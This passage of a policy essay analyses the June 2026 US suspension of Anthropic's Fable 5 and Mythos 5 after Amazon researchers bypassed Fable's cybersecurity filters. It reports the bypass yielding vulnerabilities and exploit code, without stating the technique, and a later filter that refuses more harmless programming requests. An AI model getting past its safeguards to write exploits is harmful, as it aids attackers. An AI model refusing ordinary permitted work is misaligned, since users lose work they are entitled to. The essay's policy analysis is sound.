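Z.ai has an interest in the answer, since its open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by several months. But it went beyond the lightest option for GLM-5.3, first giving the model to vetted security partners, then widening access, and publishing the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staged release is often the milder measure that the third step requires, because it keeps many of the benefits of openness while the developer can still change its mind.

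### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's models while its competitors' stayed on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the public and had filters that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's filters. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

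On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at the company, that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. That afternoon Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

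Accounts differ on whether the government tried something milder first. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the chief executive refused. A source close to the company disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

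News reports also differ on the reasons Lutnick gave. In The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Reuters reported that he warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. In The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right if he named a danger without explaining why these two models posed it and others didn't.

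In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It added that other public models could find them without any bypass, and that the ability on display was "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). These claims are compatible, because an ability can be dangerous even when a model that has it adds little to what other models can already do.

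Anthropic later tested the comparison. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 were among the models that found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya objected that a company can't present its model as uniquely dangerous and also argue that a bypass gives no meaningful help beyond public alternatives. Both claims can be true, because Mythos may be better at hacking than any other model while a particular bypass gets Fable to do only routine work. However, Anthropic's evidence is incomplete. Amazon's demonstration showed only the least that the bypass could do, so matching it with other models doesn't show the most it could do. A better test would use the same bypass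 to look for vulnerabilities that no other public model can find. Anthropic reported that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it didn't describe such a test.

### Was the restriction proportionate?

American courts wouldn't necessarily apply the four-step test to an export control, but the test is still a good way to examine this one. Keeping hacking tools from hostile intelligence services is a legitimate aim. Whether the order served that aim depends on the baseline.

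If rivals' models count and Anthropic was right about the bypass, the order fails the second step, because a foreign agency that lost Fable could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. But if the bypass could reach abilities that only Mythos had, the order removed help that no rival offered. Officials couldn't be sure on the first evening which was true. That might justify suspending access for a few days while they found out, but Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice".

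Measured against a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, a model that finds software flaws on request is dangerous whatever its rivals can do. This baseline supports the government's concern about Fable, but it supports the same concern about GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which both stayed available. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This could be a reason to set a less demanding standard for everyone, but it doesn't show that Fable was safe.

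Joint assessment leads to a rule for every developer with similar models. The government took a step towards such a rule on 26 June, when OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly over similar cybersecurity concerns. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. But the request covered only new models, so attackers could still do whatever the older ones made possible.

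The order looks weak at the third step on any of these baselines. It was aimed at foreigners but also removed Fable from Americans, and it stopped every use of the model because of a flaw in one area. Anthropic could instead have sent all requests to find or fix software flaws to an older model until it had a better filter. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export controls a blunt tool for this purpose, since they regulate transfers across borders while people abroad use AI models that stay in American data centres. The bypass is an even weaker reason for including Mythos, because Mythos never relied on Fable's stronger filters. If the worry was who might get access to Mythos, a list of approved users would have been less restrictive.

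Lutnick adopted such a list two weeks later. In a letter of 26 June, he let named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline until 1 July.

On the fourth step, the users' losses also depend on what rivals offered. Users who wanted to find simple vulnerabilities lost little, because they could switch to another model. But Fable could do other work that its competitors couldn't. It completed 16.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance jobs, about twice as many as the next-best model. So if Anthropic was right about the bypass, the order took away benefits that users couldn't easily replace, while the harm it prevented was harm that attackers could easily cause by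 other means.

### The terms of return

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, he said Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and significant computing power for government testing. Many of these terms concern later models, so they have to be judged by what they do for future safety. They would be easier to defend if competitors had the same duties, and Anthropic asked for rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

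Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If rivals offer the same help, the filter hardly slows an attacker down. It doesn't inconvenience most programmers much either, because Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, according to the company's own tests. A better argument for the filter, and one that doesn't depend on what rivals sell, is that Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests to make it less likely that a dangerous one gets through.

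Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for rating how serious a bypass is, and the scale counts rivals' models as part of the baseline. One of its four scores measures how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If that score is zero, the rating stops there and the bypass counts as informational. Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021, to show how a rating can change "because the baseline moved". A bypass would have been serious then if it let a model discover the flaw before any other tool could. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

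This is sensible for deciding which bypass to fix first, but riskier for deciding whether to fix one at all. If a careless competitor released an unprotected model tomorrow, the ratings for bypasses of Fable that gave the same help would drop to zero, as would those for similar bypasses of every other protected model. Reviewers may raise a rating if they think the formula underestimates the danger. They could also record a second score against the tools available on a fixed date, which would show whether a rating had fallen because defences improved or because another company had released something dangerous.
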